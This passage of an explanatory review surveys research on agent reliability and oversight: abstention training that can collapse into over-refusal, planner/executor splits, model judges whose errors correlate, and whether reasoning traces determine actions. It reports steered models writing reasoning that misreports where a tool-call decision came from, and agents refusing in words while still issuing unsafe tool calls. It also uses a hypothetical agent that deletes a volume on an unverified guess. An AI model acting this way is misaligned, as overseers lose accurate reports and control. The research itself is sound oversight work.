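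Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. They measured how often an earlier version of the model had answered each question correctly, gave a larger reward for abstaining on those it usually got wrong, and adjusted the reward if the model began to refuse too much. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to search, this raised the share of answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

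Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of a related failure. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(*v*), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number *v* into a probability. Training changes *v* through two forces, the reward and a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Both are multiplied by

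σ′(*v*) = σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)),

which approaches zero as answering becomes rare. So the pull that ought to prevent a collapse disappears just when the model needs it. In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve, within ten training steps.

Che and colleagues no longer let the model decide whether to answer. It always produces an answer and a confidence score, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate scores. At deployment, a separate rule withholds any answer whose score is too low. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same division. Hintsanen argues for this kind of separation between generating candidates and deciding which to commit, although Che and colleagues arrived at it from a problem in optimisation.

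In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead had the model itself decide whether to answer. The user states a target in the prompt, such as 90%, and the model should answer only when it is at least that likely to be right. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed, with the model behaving the same whatever the target was.

He and colleagues found the cause in a routine step of the training method, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group where half of the responses are right and half are wrong, right responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn −1 if the target is 50%. If the target is 90%, they earn 1 and −9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the model receives the same signal at either target, and the larger penalty that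 was supposed to make it more careful has no effect.

They removed the division, and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that the largest penalties wouldn't destabilise training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. On a revised version of SimpleQA, even their 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by 37 points on average. A model can abstain at the right times only if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and the 30-billion-parameter model mostly couldn't do this for obscure facts.

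### Fewer calls, one context

Even a model with perfect incentives costs money to run. The check in the *Nature* paper needs three calls to the model, while a plain answer needs one. Yao and colleagues' majority vote needed 21 attempts. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, checking each one would multiply both the cost and the delay.

A single context keeps everything the model has read and written in one prompt, so nobody has to decide which parts the next step will need. If a designer splits the work between components, each receives only what another passes on. The executor may get the instruction "delete vol-7" without the sentence that explained why.

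The receiving software can also make a model guess. If a model accurately writes "unknown" in a field that accepts only "used" or "unused", the harness will return the record until the model picks one of the two. Adding a third value would fix this, but then every program that later reads the field would have to handle that value.

Habit is probably another reason systems run reasoning and action together. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues observe in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* that researchers have largely settled on planning one step at a time because they assume an agent must monitor each result as it comes in. Otani and colleagues question whether this is necessary for well-defined tasks that involve looking things up in data.

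### Planner, executor and memory

The main early alternative was ReWOO (2023), short for "reasoning without observation". A planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and the tools then run in order. ReWOO was originally designed largely for efficiency. Hu and colleagues explain that separating planning from execution reduces the repeated exchanges between model and tools.

*ReWOO* also turned out to have a safety advantage, as *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) points out. Software can check a finished plan, estimate its cost or send it to a supervisor before any step with side effects runs. If the storage agent's plan includes "delete vol-7", someone can remove that step before the agent has done anything. In a ReAct loop, the model may not write the delete command until just before it runs.

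The drawback is that the planner has to choose the steps before it has any results. It can plan to look up the owner of vol-7, but the lookup may then show that the audit team owns it. Unless the plan already includes a branch for that case, the planner has to stop and plan again. *ReWOO*-style planning therefore suits tasks in which the steps are predictable and the results only supply values for later steps.

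Later designs used separate models, or separate calls to one model, for reasoning and action. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a design for agents that use websites, has a planner that writes high-level steps and an executor that turns them into clicks and keystrokes. The argument for this split is that one model doing both tends to lose track of the overall task when the task is long.

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, reports a small experiment that measured the drawbacks of such a split. It compared three designs built on GPT-4o. In the first, one component planned, ran tools and kept the memory. The second had a planner and an executor that shared a memory. The third had a planner, an executor and a separate memory that the other two consulted only when needed. Each design attempted 15 tasks from MCPBench, a test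 of tool use, at each of six levels of distraction, ranging from 6 to 25 irrelevant extras.

All three designs completed every task. Sompalle also scored the quality of the work from 0 to 10 on five measures, and with few distractors the single component beat the full split on all of them:

| Measure | One component | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arguments in tool calls | 8.08 | 7.12 |
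| Suitable choice of tools | 7.80 | 6.94 |
| Grounding | 7.49 | 7.37 |
| Awareness of which steps depend on others | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Effectiveness of planning | 4.77 | 4.63 |

Sompalle's explanation is that GPT-4o used the raw record of its own tool calls as a kind of chain of thought, and that the planner lost this record in the full split. The two largest gaps fit this explanation, since both concern details of tool calls, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

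The full split's delay grew the least as distractors were added. With 6 distractors, the single component took 71 seconds, the partial split 108 and the full split 189. With 25, they took 231, 244 and 260. The full split's time rose by only 38%, while the single component's more than tripled. Sompalle attributes the single component's increase to the model rereading its growing record at every step.

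Sompalle concludes that separate roles work better at scale, but even with 25 distractors the single component was 29 seconds faster. If both kept slowing at their average rates, the full split would become faster at about 31 distractors, more than anyone tested.

The partial split did worst. It did not score best on any of the five measures, only 94.29% of its tool calls succeeded, and it was slower than the single component at both ends of the range. Sompalle calls it an anti-pattern because it adds communication overhead between two components and still fills their shared memory with clutter.

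With 15 tasks per setting, the differences of 0.12 and 0.14 in the table could easily be noise. The results also may not hold for current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and doesn't write a separate reasoning trace before it answers, as current models do. A newer model might depend less on the raw record, or might handle a long context so well that splitting helps even less.

The experiment also can't show whether separating guesses from actions prevents harmful mistakes, because every design completed every task. Grounding is the measure closest to warrant, and the single component scored the same as the split designs or slightly better on it.

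### Drexler's narrow roles

In *Role Architectures* (2023), Eric Drexler argues for dividing the work to make systems safer rather than faster. He proposes giving language models narrow roles in short, self-contained tasks, each with set inputs and a set range of actions. Some models propose plans, others evaluate them, and others carry them out in small steps. People choose among options that AI systems evaluate and explain.

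The argument doesn't require any single model to be trustworthy. It is hard to guarantee that a general-purpose model will behave well in every situation, but much easier to get acceptable behaviour in one narrow role. If little depends on any one proposal, evaluation or action, the system can survive an occasional serious mistake. For the storage agent, one model might list volumes that look idle and another might look for reasons to keep each one. A person would then pick a few to archive before anything is deleted.

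Drexler expects the extra roles to add very little expense, because similar roles may need only different prompts, and cross-checks use computing time rather than salaried staff. Sompalle's figures suggest that this is too optimistic about delay. With few distractors, three components took 2.7 times as long as one, and the work was slightly worse. The delay would hardly matter to someone planning a bridge, but it would to a programmer waiting for an answer. Two extra minutes of computing would still cost less than paying a second engineer to check the work.

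Drexler and Sompalle agree more about memory. Drexler warns that a lasting memory weakens the separation between tasks, and wants its contents to be readable so that people can audit where they came from. Sompalle's worst design was the one whose components shared a memory. This only weakly supports Drexler's warning, because that design's problems were clutter and delay, but a shared memory would also let one component's guess reach the others.

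One of Drexler's premises does not apply to models trained with the reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues describe. He stresses that base language models learn by predicting text and not by observing the outcomes of their own goal-directed actions, which is part of why he treats them as safe material to build with. Reinforcement learning trains models on those outcomes. Drexler did anticipate that further training might create strong preferences. Narrow roles could be even more valuable for such models, but assuming that a model will stay within its role would be less safe.

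Sompalle's experiment can't show whether Drexler is right about safety, since none of its three designs had an evaluator. If the executor carries out whatever the planner sends, it will carry out the planner's bad guesses too. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the choice between bounded services and more integrated agents as a trade-off among autonomy, robustness and oversight. Separating the planner from the executor without adding an evaluator loses some speed and doesn't necessarily add any oversight.

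How much an evaluator could add depends on what it receives. If it gets only the planner's sentence "vol-7 is unused", it can't tell whether the planner found this out or made it up. With the access records and the owner's name as well, it can notice that nobody has asked the audit team.

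## How a model's guess comes to be treated as evidence

Suppose a developer gives the storage agent a tool called `usage_expert`. The agent sends it a volume's access records, and it returns a short verdict, such as "vol-7 is unused". The tool is a second language model whose only input is those records. The harness adds the verdict to the prompt as a tool result, just as it would add the owner's name from a database. The header correctly marks the verdict as coming from a tool, but the verdict adds no information about the volume beyond what was already in the records.

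In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim crosses a trusted interface and the system then treats it as an observation. The claim may well be true, but its status has risen without any new evidence for it.

### Warrant and the three classes of tool

Romanchuk and Bondar define the warrant of a proposition P as a pair,

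warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩,

where O is the set of observations that ground P and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to P. One warrant is stronger than another if it contains more observations or a stronger set of validated rules. A rule counts as validated if people have established its correctness independently, as with a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

A step is epistemically relevant if it increases the warrant by adding a new observation or a new validated rule. Looking up the owner of vol-7 qualifies, but sending the same access records to a second model does not, because the second model's verdict is neither an observation nor a validated rule.

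Laundering occurs when a claim enters an interface with weak warrant and leaves with strong warrant, and no epistemically relevant step took place in between. (By their own definition the warrant can't have grown, so "strong" must refer to the warrant that the system assigns.)

To prevent this, they sort tools into three classes. Observer tools, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the outside world. Computation tools transform existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting volumes by the date of their last read. Generator tools, which include every language model, produce new propositions. The system may treat the results of observers and computations as observations, but not those of generators.

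### The code path

Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the problem with a short program built on the ReAct loop, in which reasoning and tool calls alternate:

1. The harness gives the agent's model, GPT-5-mini, a name and description for each tool. One tool is `risk_expert`, which "assesses task risk".
2. The model calls `risk_expert`. The harness runs the tool's function, which sends the task to a second model, GPT-5.2.
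3. The harness appends the second model's reply to the conversation with the role "tool".
4. The harness asks the first model to suggest an action, and the model does so with the reply in its prompt.

The model's guess starts being treated as evidence in step 3. It gets the same role a database record would, and nothing in the conversation shows that a model wrote it. Replacing GPT-5.2 with a better model would not change that role.

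This program only attaches a label and never explicitly raises a claim's status. How much weight the first model gives the reply depends on its training, which Romanchuk and Bondar don't measure. In two of their other examples, the system does raise a claim's status explicitly. In one, a program adds a second agent's comment that the "analysis is correct" to a claim's list of evidence, then marks the claim "validated". In the other, a medical tool returns a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The system records the diagnosis as an observation, then allows the agent to state it without qualification.

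To fix this, they base a result's status on the class of tool that produced it. The faulty version of their function returns "strong" for any tool result. The corrected version returns "strong" only for a confirmed result from an observer, and "weak" for everything from a generator. Romanchuk has also drafted rules that build on this distinction to define which statements are permitted.

### The self-licensing theorem

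Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a proof that circular justification is inevitable in agents of the usual design. They make three assumptions:

1. The agent's claims and the outputs of its tools belong to the same set of propositions, P, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of tool.
3. A function A gives each proposition a status (assertive, conditional or refusal), and propositions generated by models may influence the status it gives.

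The proof then runs as follows:

1. The agent's model generates a proposition p₁.
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂.
3. By assumption 2, the system accepts p₂ as an observation.
4. By assumption 3, p₂ influences A(p₁), the status of p₁.
5. Since p₂ is also in P, a proposition of the same type as p₁ helps to determine the status of p₁.
6. The same kind of process produced both propositions, so the output of that process influences its own status.

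The paper concludes that a better second model can't remove the circularity, and that having one model judge another is "structurally unsound" unless the system distinguishes between classes of tool.

The proof supports only the weaker conclusion that generated claims can influence the status of generated claims, which is close to what assumption 3 already stated. An argument for p₁ is circular if p₁ is among its grounds, but here the grounds are p₂, a different proposition from a different model. If two witnesses describe a car accident, it isn't circular to believe the first more firmly because the second agrees. It would be a mistake only if the second would have agreed whatever had happened. The proof doesn't address how often the second model agrees with false claims, so it can't show that the model's agreement is worthless.

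It does show that a system of this design can't distinguish a status based on a database record from one based on another model's opinion. Someone investigating the deletion of vol-7 could trace the decision back only as far as `usage_expert`. Dropping assumption 2 would fix this and would take little work, because the developer who adds a tool usually knows whether it uses a model.

### What a second model's agreement is worth

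Suppose the pneumonia diagnosis has a 0.65 probability of being right, and a second model checks it. The checker agrees with 80% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 such diagnoses, 650 are right and the checker agrees with 520 of them. The other 350 are wrong and it agrees with 105 of those. When the checker agrees, the probability that the diagnosis is right is therefore

520 / (520 + 105) ≈ 0.83.

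When the checker disagrees, the probability that the diagnosis is right drops from 0.65 to about 0.35. If the checker agreed equally often with right and wrong diagnoses, its agreement would leave the probability at 0.65.

A second model can therefore add support, and the rule that a generator's output is always weak goes too far. Romanchuk and Bondar could reasonably reply that somebody must have measured the 80% and the 30% by testing the checker on cases with known answers. Those tests are observations, and the rule for combining probabilities is validated, so the calculation meets their definition of an epistemically relevant step. The support comes from the checker's record on those tests, which a harness lacks when it puts only a verdict into the prompt.

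The checker must also be able to tell a correct guess from a wrong one. A volume holding the yearly audit files can have the same access records as one that nobody needs. Since `usage_expert` receives only those records, it is just as likely to return "unused" for the first as for the second. Its agreement adds no evidence in such cases, however capable the model is.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to study 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They subtracted the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were right and called the difference the verifier gain. The gain in the pneumonia example is 18 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to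 their own.

Gains were also larger for logic and mathematics than for factual recall. A finished Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it. Whether anyone needs vol-7 is a question of fact that general knowledge can't answer.

### When models make the same mistakes

In the pneumonia example, the 30% has to be the rate at which the checker accepts the first model's own mistakes. A checker might reject most wrong diagnoses but accept the ones the first model tends to make, because both models learned the same misconceptions.

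Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims. With independent errors, the checker accepts 30% of the first model's mistakes, as in the example. Among 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Here is what those correlations would do to the diagnosis, if the checker still agreed with 80% of right ones:

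| Correlation between errors | Share of the first model's mistakes that the checker accepts | Probability that the diagnosis is right after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 30% | 0.83 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 48% | 0.76 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 55% | 0.73 |

Choosing a checker from another model family recovers only a little of the lost support. In one measurement, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. These figures come from a simple classifier that reads each model's internal activations. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families had the higher rate.

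Lu and colleagues' results are more favourable to mixing model families. Their checkers reasoned before giving a verdict and judged answers that other models had written, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge a fixed set of claims without reasoning. The strongest lesson from the two studies is probably to avoid having a model check its own work.

Other researchers have found that models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines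 AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it shares the mistake.

Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily correct a wrong guess. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

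The overlap extends beyond multiple choice to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the overlap in failures between each pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%, so testing checkers in pairs can underestimate how often a whole panel fails together. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would look like shared errors.

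Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

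When all nine judges agreed, their verdict matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still evidence that a verdict was right, because the panel's majority verdicts matched the annotators' only 72.0% of the time overall. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings.

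The simplest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model again. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent, but only 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. Across all of Ding's tests, models were somewhat more likely to be right when they repeated an answer, so repetition is weak evidence that the answer is correct. This fits Kalai and colleagues' finding that abstaining when two answers disagree improved scores that penalise errors.

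### How one guess becomes several records

Unlike repeated sampling, copying a guess gives the model no chance to produce a different answer. Suppose the storage agent writes in its reasoning trace that vol-7 is "probably unused". At the end of the session, a model summarises the work and shortens this to "vol-7: unused". The harness saves that line to the agent's long-term memory. A week later, a second agent retrieves it and sends a third agent the message "Records confirm that vol-7 is unused."

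The third agent can now find a session summary, a memory entry and a message that agree, but all three are copies of one guess. A copy agrees with the original whether the original is right or wrong, so by the calculation above it adds no support. Counting the three as separate sources would make the guess look well established.

The copies also sound more certain than the original, because the summary dropped "probably" and the message added "confirm". Romanchuk and Bondar call the general problem warrant erosion. When a model interprets or rewrites a claim, the link between the claim and what would make it true can break, and that link survives reliably only if the designers built something to preserve it.

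Memory also exposes a gap in their three classes of tool. Retrieving an entry from memory is a database query, which they class as an observer. The query observes that the memory contains the words "vol-7: unused", but it doesn't observe the volume. A harness that trusted every database query would therefore treat the guess as evidence, even if it had labelled all its tools. To prevent this, the label has to stay with the claim as it moves through the system.

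*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, similarly recommends that each memory entry record its source, date, supporting evidence and history of changes, and whether it is a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision. Without this information, a later check can examine only the entry's wording.

The current memory systems in the survey all provide some support for tracing how entries are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between entries or checks entries against evidence. If the audit team later told an agent that vol-7 holds its files, the memory might keep both entries, and the next agent would act on whichever one its search returned.

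### Records of where a claim came from

A provenance record shows where a claim came from and what happened to it. Wang and colleagues describe it as a graph. Some nodes are pieces of content, such as documents, tool outputs and claims. Others are events, such as tool calls and memory reads. Each link between nodes has a type.

The types distinguish influence from support. The memory entry about vol-7 may cause an agent to delete the volume without giving it a good reason to. If a record showed only that the agent "used" the entry, the deletion would look better justified than it was.

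Some links are also much harder to establish than others:

| Link | How it enters the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A step used some content | The harness logs it | The message about vol-7 was in the prompt when the agent generated the delete command. |
| A step depended on some content | Someone changes or removes the content and runs the step again | Without the message, the agent looks up the owner instead. |
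| Evidence supports a claim | A person or a model compares the two | The access records support "no recent reads" but not "unused". |
| The agent cites a source | The agent declares it | The message attributes the claim to "records". |

More detailed logging improves only the first row. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep ordinary step-by-step logs and spend the rest of their budget on replaying runs and carefully judging support. They consider the agent's own citations the weakest kind of link.

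Using a model to judge whether the evidence supports a claim brings back the problem of the second model. But this judge is in a better position than `usage_expert` because it has a narrower question and the material needed to answer it. It can compare the word "unused" with records that show only a lack of reads. Developers can also measure how often it accepts claims that go beyond their evidence, which gives it the kind of track record the calculation requires.

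A good provenance record would let a gate at the delete command trace the summary, the memory entry and the message back to one note, and detect that the note was based only on a lack of reads. Once the audit team objected, the harness could also follow the record's links forward from the original guess and mark every copy as invalid.

How well this works in practice is uncertain. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through memory to action and recovery. Detailed records can also expose passwords and confidential documents. The survey's descriptions of tracing systems don't mention any protection against later edits to the log. A digital signature could reveal such edits, but it wouldn't show that the judgments about what the evidence supports were correct.

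A reasoning trace can't fill the gaps, because the model writes it and the harness doesn't measure it. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory entry it never mentions. A line in the trace such as "the message confirms that vol-7 is unused, so I will delete it" is a declared link, like any other citation. Finding out whether the message mattered would require running the step again without it.

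## Whether the written reasoning determines the action

Suppose the storage agent is about to delete vol-7, and a gate first checks the reasoning trace written before the command. If the trace includes the possibility that the audit team needs the volume, the gate can block the command. This works only if the action depends on the trace, or if the trace is at least an accurate record of what the action depends on. A model might instead choose deletion first and then write a plausible case for it, or write that it will ask the audit team and delete the volume anyway.

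To find out which of these happens, researchers have to change the model's internal state or its reasoning and see whether the action changes, because reading more traces can't show it. Experiments published in 2026 made both kinds of change, and their results seem to conflict.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked inside two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, for the decision to call a tool. Each prompt in their main benchmark, When2Call, contains a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. Depending on the prompt, the model should call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or state that the tools can't help. A second test, built from the BFCL benchmark, mixes requests that an available tool can meet with requests that none can.

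As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model wrote its first reasoning token. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the model would end up calling a tool. The probe computes

*ŷ* = σ(**w** · **x**),

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of learned weights and σ again turns the result into a probability.

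The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Before any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The probe's prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

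A good prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. If the list of tools is empty, anyone can predict that the model won't call one. The researchers therefore tried to change the decision. They averaged the activations for cases with a tool call (μ₊) and without one (μ₋), and added the difference to the model's activations **h** as it ran:

**h**′ = **h** + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away. This technique is called steering. Each cell below shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the strongest setting:

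| Model and test | Calls suppressed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only tool was `set_volume`. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music and declined. With steering, it wrote the same thing, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

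GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered reasoning with the original. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that Qwen3-4B made only when steered. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call mainly with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, an obstacle was acknowledged but dismissed. Suppressing a call usually made the reasoning longer and more hesitant instead.

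This is good evidence that a trace can misreport where a decision came from. It is weaker evidence that the trace has no effect on the action, because the steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning and could have changed the action by changing the reasoning. In the paper's comparison for Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the same steering added calls in 62% of cases with reasoning on but only 29% with it off, and the other three comparisons went in the same direction. If the reasoning only followed a decision already made, switching it off should have made little difference. The more likely explanation is that the reasoning moved the model further in the direction of the steering, though this is my inference and not an established fact.

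### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, changed the reasoning itself. They built a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. It sees the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The full history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current locks by tracking the toggles.

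The researchers measured what share of attempts to move or delete a log file targeted locked files. Without reasoning, the share was 22.8% for Qwen3-8B and 15.2% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. When the models reasoned before each command, it fell to about 2% and 4%, respectively. Most of this reduction remained when the software removed all earlier reasoning from the prompt, so it came mainly from the new reasoning at each step.

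To find out what in the reasoning helped, they took 400 saved prompts per model and put different material where the reasoning would go:

| Material before the command | Qwen3-8B, attempts at locked files | Qwen3.5-9B, attempts at locked files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every lock and location | 32% | 16% |
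| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

These rates aren't comparable with those for whole episodes, because the saved prompts came from later turns and the model always chose its most probable next token. The dots, which gave the model extra processing without any content, didn't help. The accurate table helped less than the reasoning did, and the models often moved files that the table listed as locked.

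The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43. It had moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the false reasoning had almost as much effect as actually unlocking the file. Qwen3.5-9B went from 0 to 41 of 104 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history affected whether either model moved the file in at most two pairs.

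A harder version toggled the file once before the decision, so the model had to reverse the value it had read. Qwen3-8B still followed the supplied reasoning, and swapping that reasoning raised moves of the locked file from 4 to 39 of 122 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, and the swap raised its moves only from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs. It rarely moved the file even when its own reasoning was about an unlocked one, which probably left little for the swap to change.

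The models seem to have followed the plan in the reasoning more than any single fact. When the researchers edited only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. A gate that corrected "vol-7 is unused" in a finished trace but left "so I will delete it" might therefore not prevent the deletion.

Old conclusions can also mislead a model. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and a new toggle then locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 with it. The mistakes that remained with fresh reasoning all involved files that had been toggled before. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut the unsafe moves made with fresh reasoning from 26 to 13, which suggests that the model had been confusing one toggle with another.

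Swapping reasoning traces shows that a trace can control the next action, but it can't establish that a model's natural traces mention everything that influenced them. Mouseli and Moayedi also did not test whether a monitor could use the traces to catch mistakes.

### How a preference forms during reasoning

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's decisions formed as it reasoned. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a nine-by-nine grid, moving left, right, up or down to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move.

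The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning, not much above the 0.25 of a random choice, and 0.92 over the final quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. So the move was mostly undecided at the start, unlike the tool-call decisions that Esakkiraja's probes could predict.

In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model committed to a move. The preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. A monitor that waited for such a sentence would detect the decision late, though still before the harness carried it out. The second half of the reasoning may still have affected the decision, because the researchers identified the settling point by looking back from the end.

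They also combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. Across 396 pairs, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with only 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the prompt's original decision. This held even when they transplanted only the first tenth of a trace.

The researchers appended a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move if the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, but did so only 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed it 9.6% of the time. The weaker effect on confident choices may help explain why the wrong conclusions that Han and colleagues planted in their business assistant's reasoning mostly failed, although that experiment used a different model and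 task.

The "belief-action gap" in the paper's title measures whether a move makes good use of information the model seems to have. Let *q* be a probe's estimate of the model's beliefs about the current state *s*, *g* the value the model seems to place on a state, and T(*s*, *a*) the state that follows move *a*. The gap for a chosen move *a* is

R = max over *a′* of E_q[*g*(T(*s*, *a′*))] − E_q[*g*(T(*s*, *a*))],

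where E_q is the average over states weighted by *q*. It is zero if no other move has a higher expected value. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes located the agent less accurately afterwards. This suggests that reasoning improved the use of information rather than the information itself.

The figures are rough because the inferred values correctly predicted only 45.2% of moves in new cases after reasoning, and fewer before it. But the model sometimes failed to use information it had. In three cases, it chose a direction even though it correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked that direction.

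### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, found that agents built on several leading models wrote refusals that followed the safety policy, yet still proposed the unsafe tool calls. Blocking the calls didn't necessarily stop the agents from proposing them. An operator who looked only at the conversation, or only at the executed calls, could have thought an agent had acted carefully when its unsafe call had been blocked.

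*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses 2,304 prompts to compare five models' chat replies with their tool calls. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safely it used tools. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, an internal signal that accompanies refusals was weaker when the model was selecting an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal explains only part of the problem.

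A refusal addressed to the user is a statement, though, and may come after the action. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes open-weight models that declined a harmful request in words after they had issued a search call for it, so the refusal can't have determined the call. The storage agent could likewise reply "I won't delete vol-7 without asking the audit team" after the harness has run the delete command. Such cases are a good reason to check tool calls directly, but they don't contradict the swap experiments, in which the reasoning came before the action.

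### When the findings are compatible

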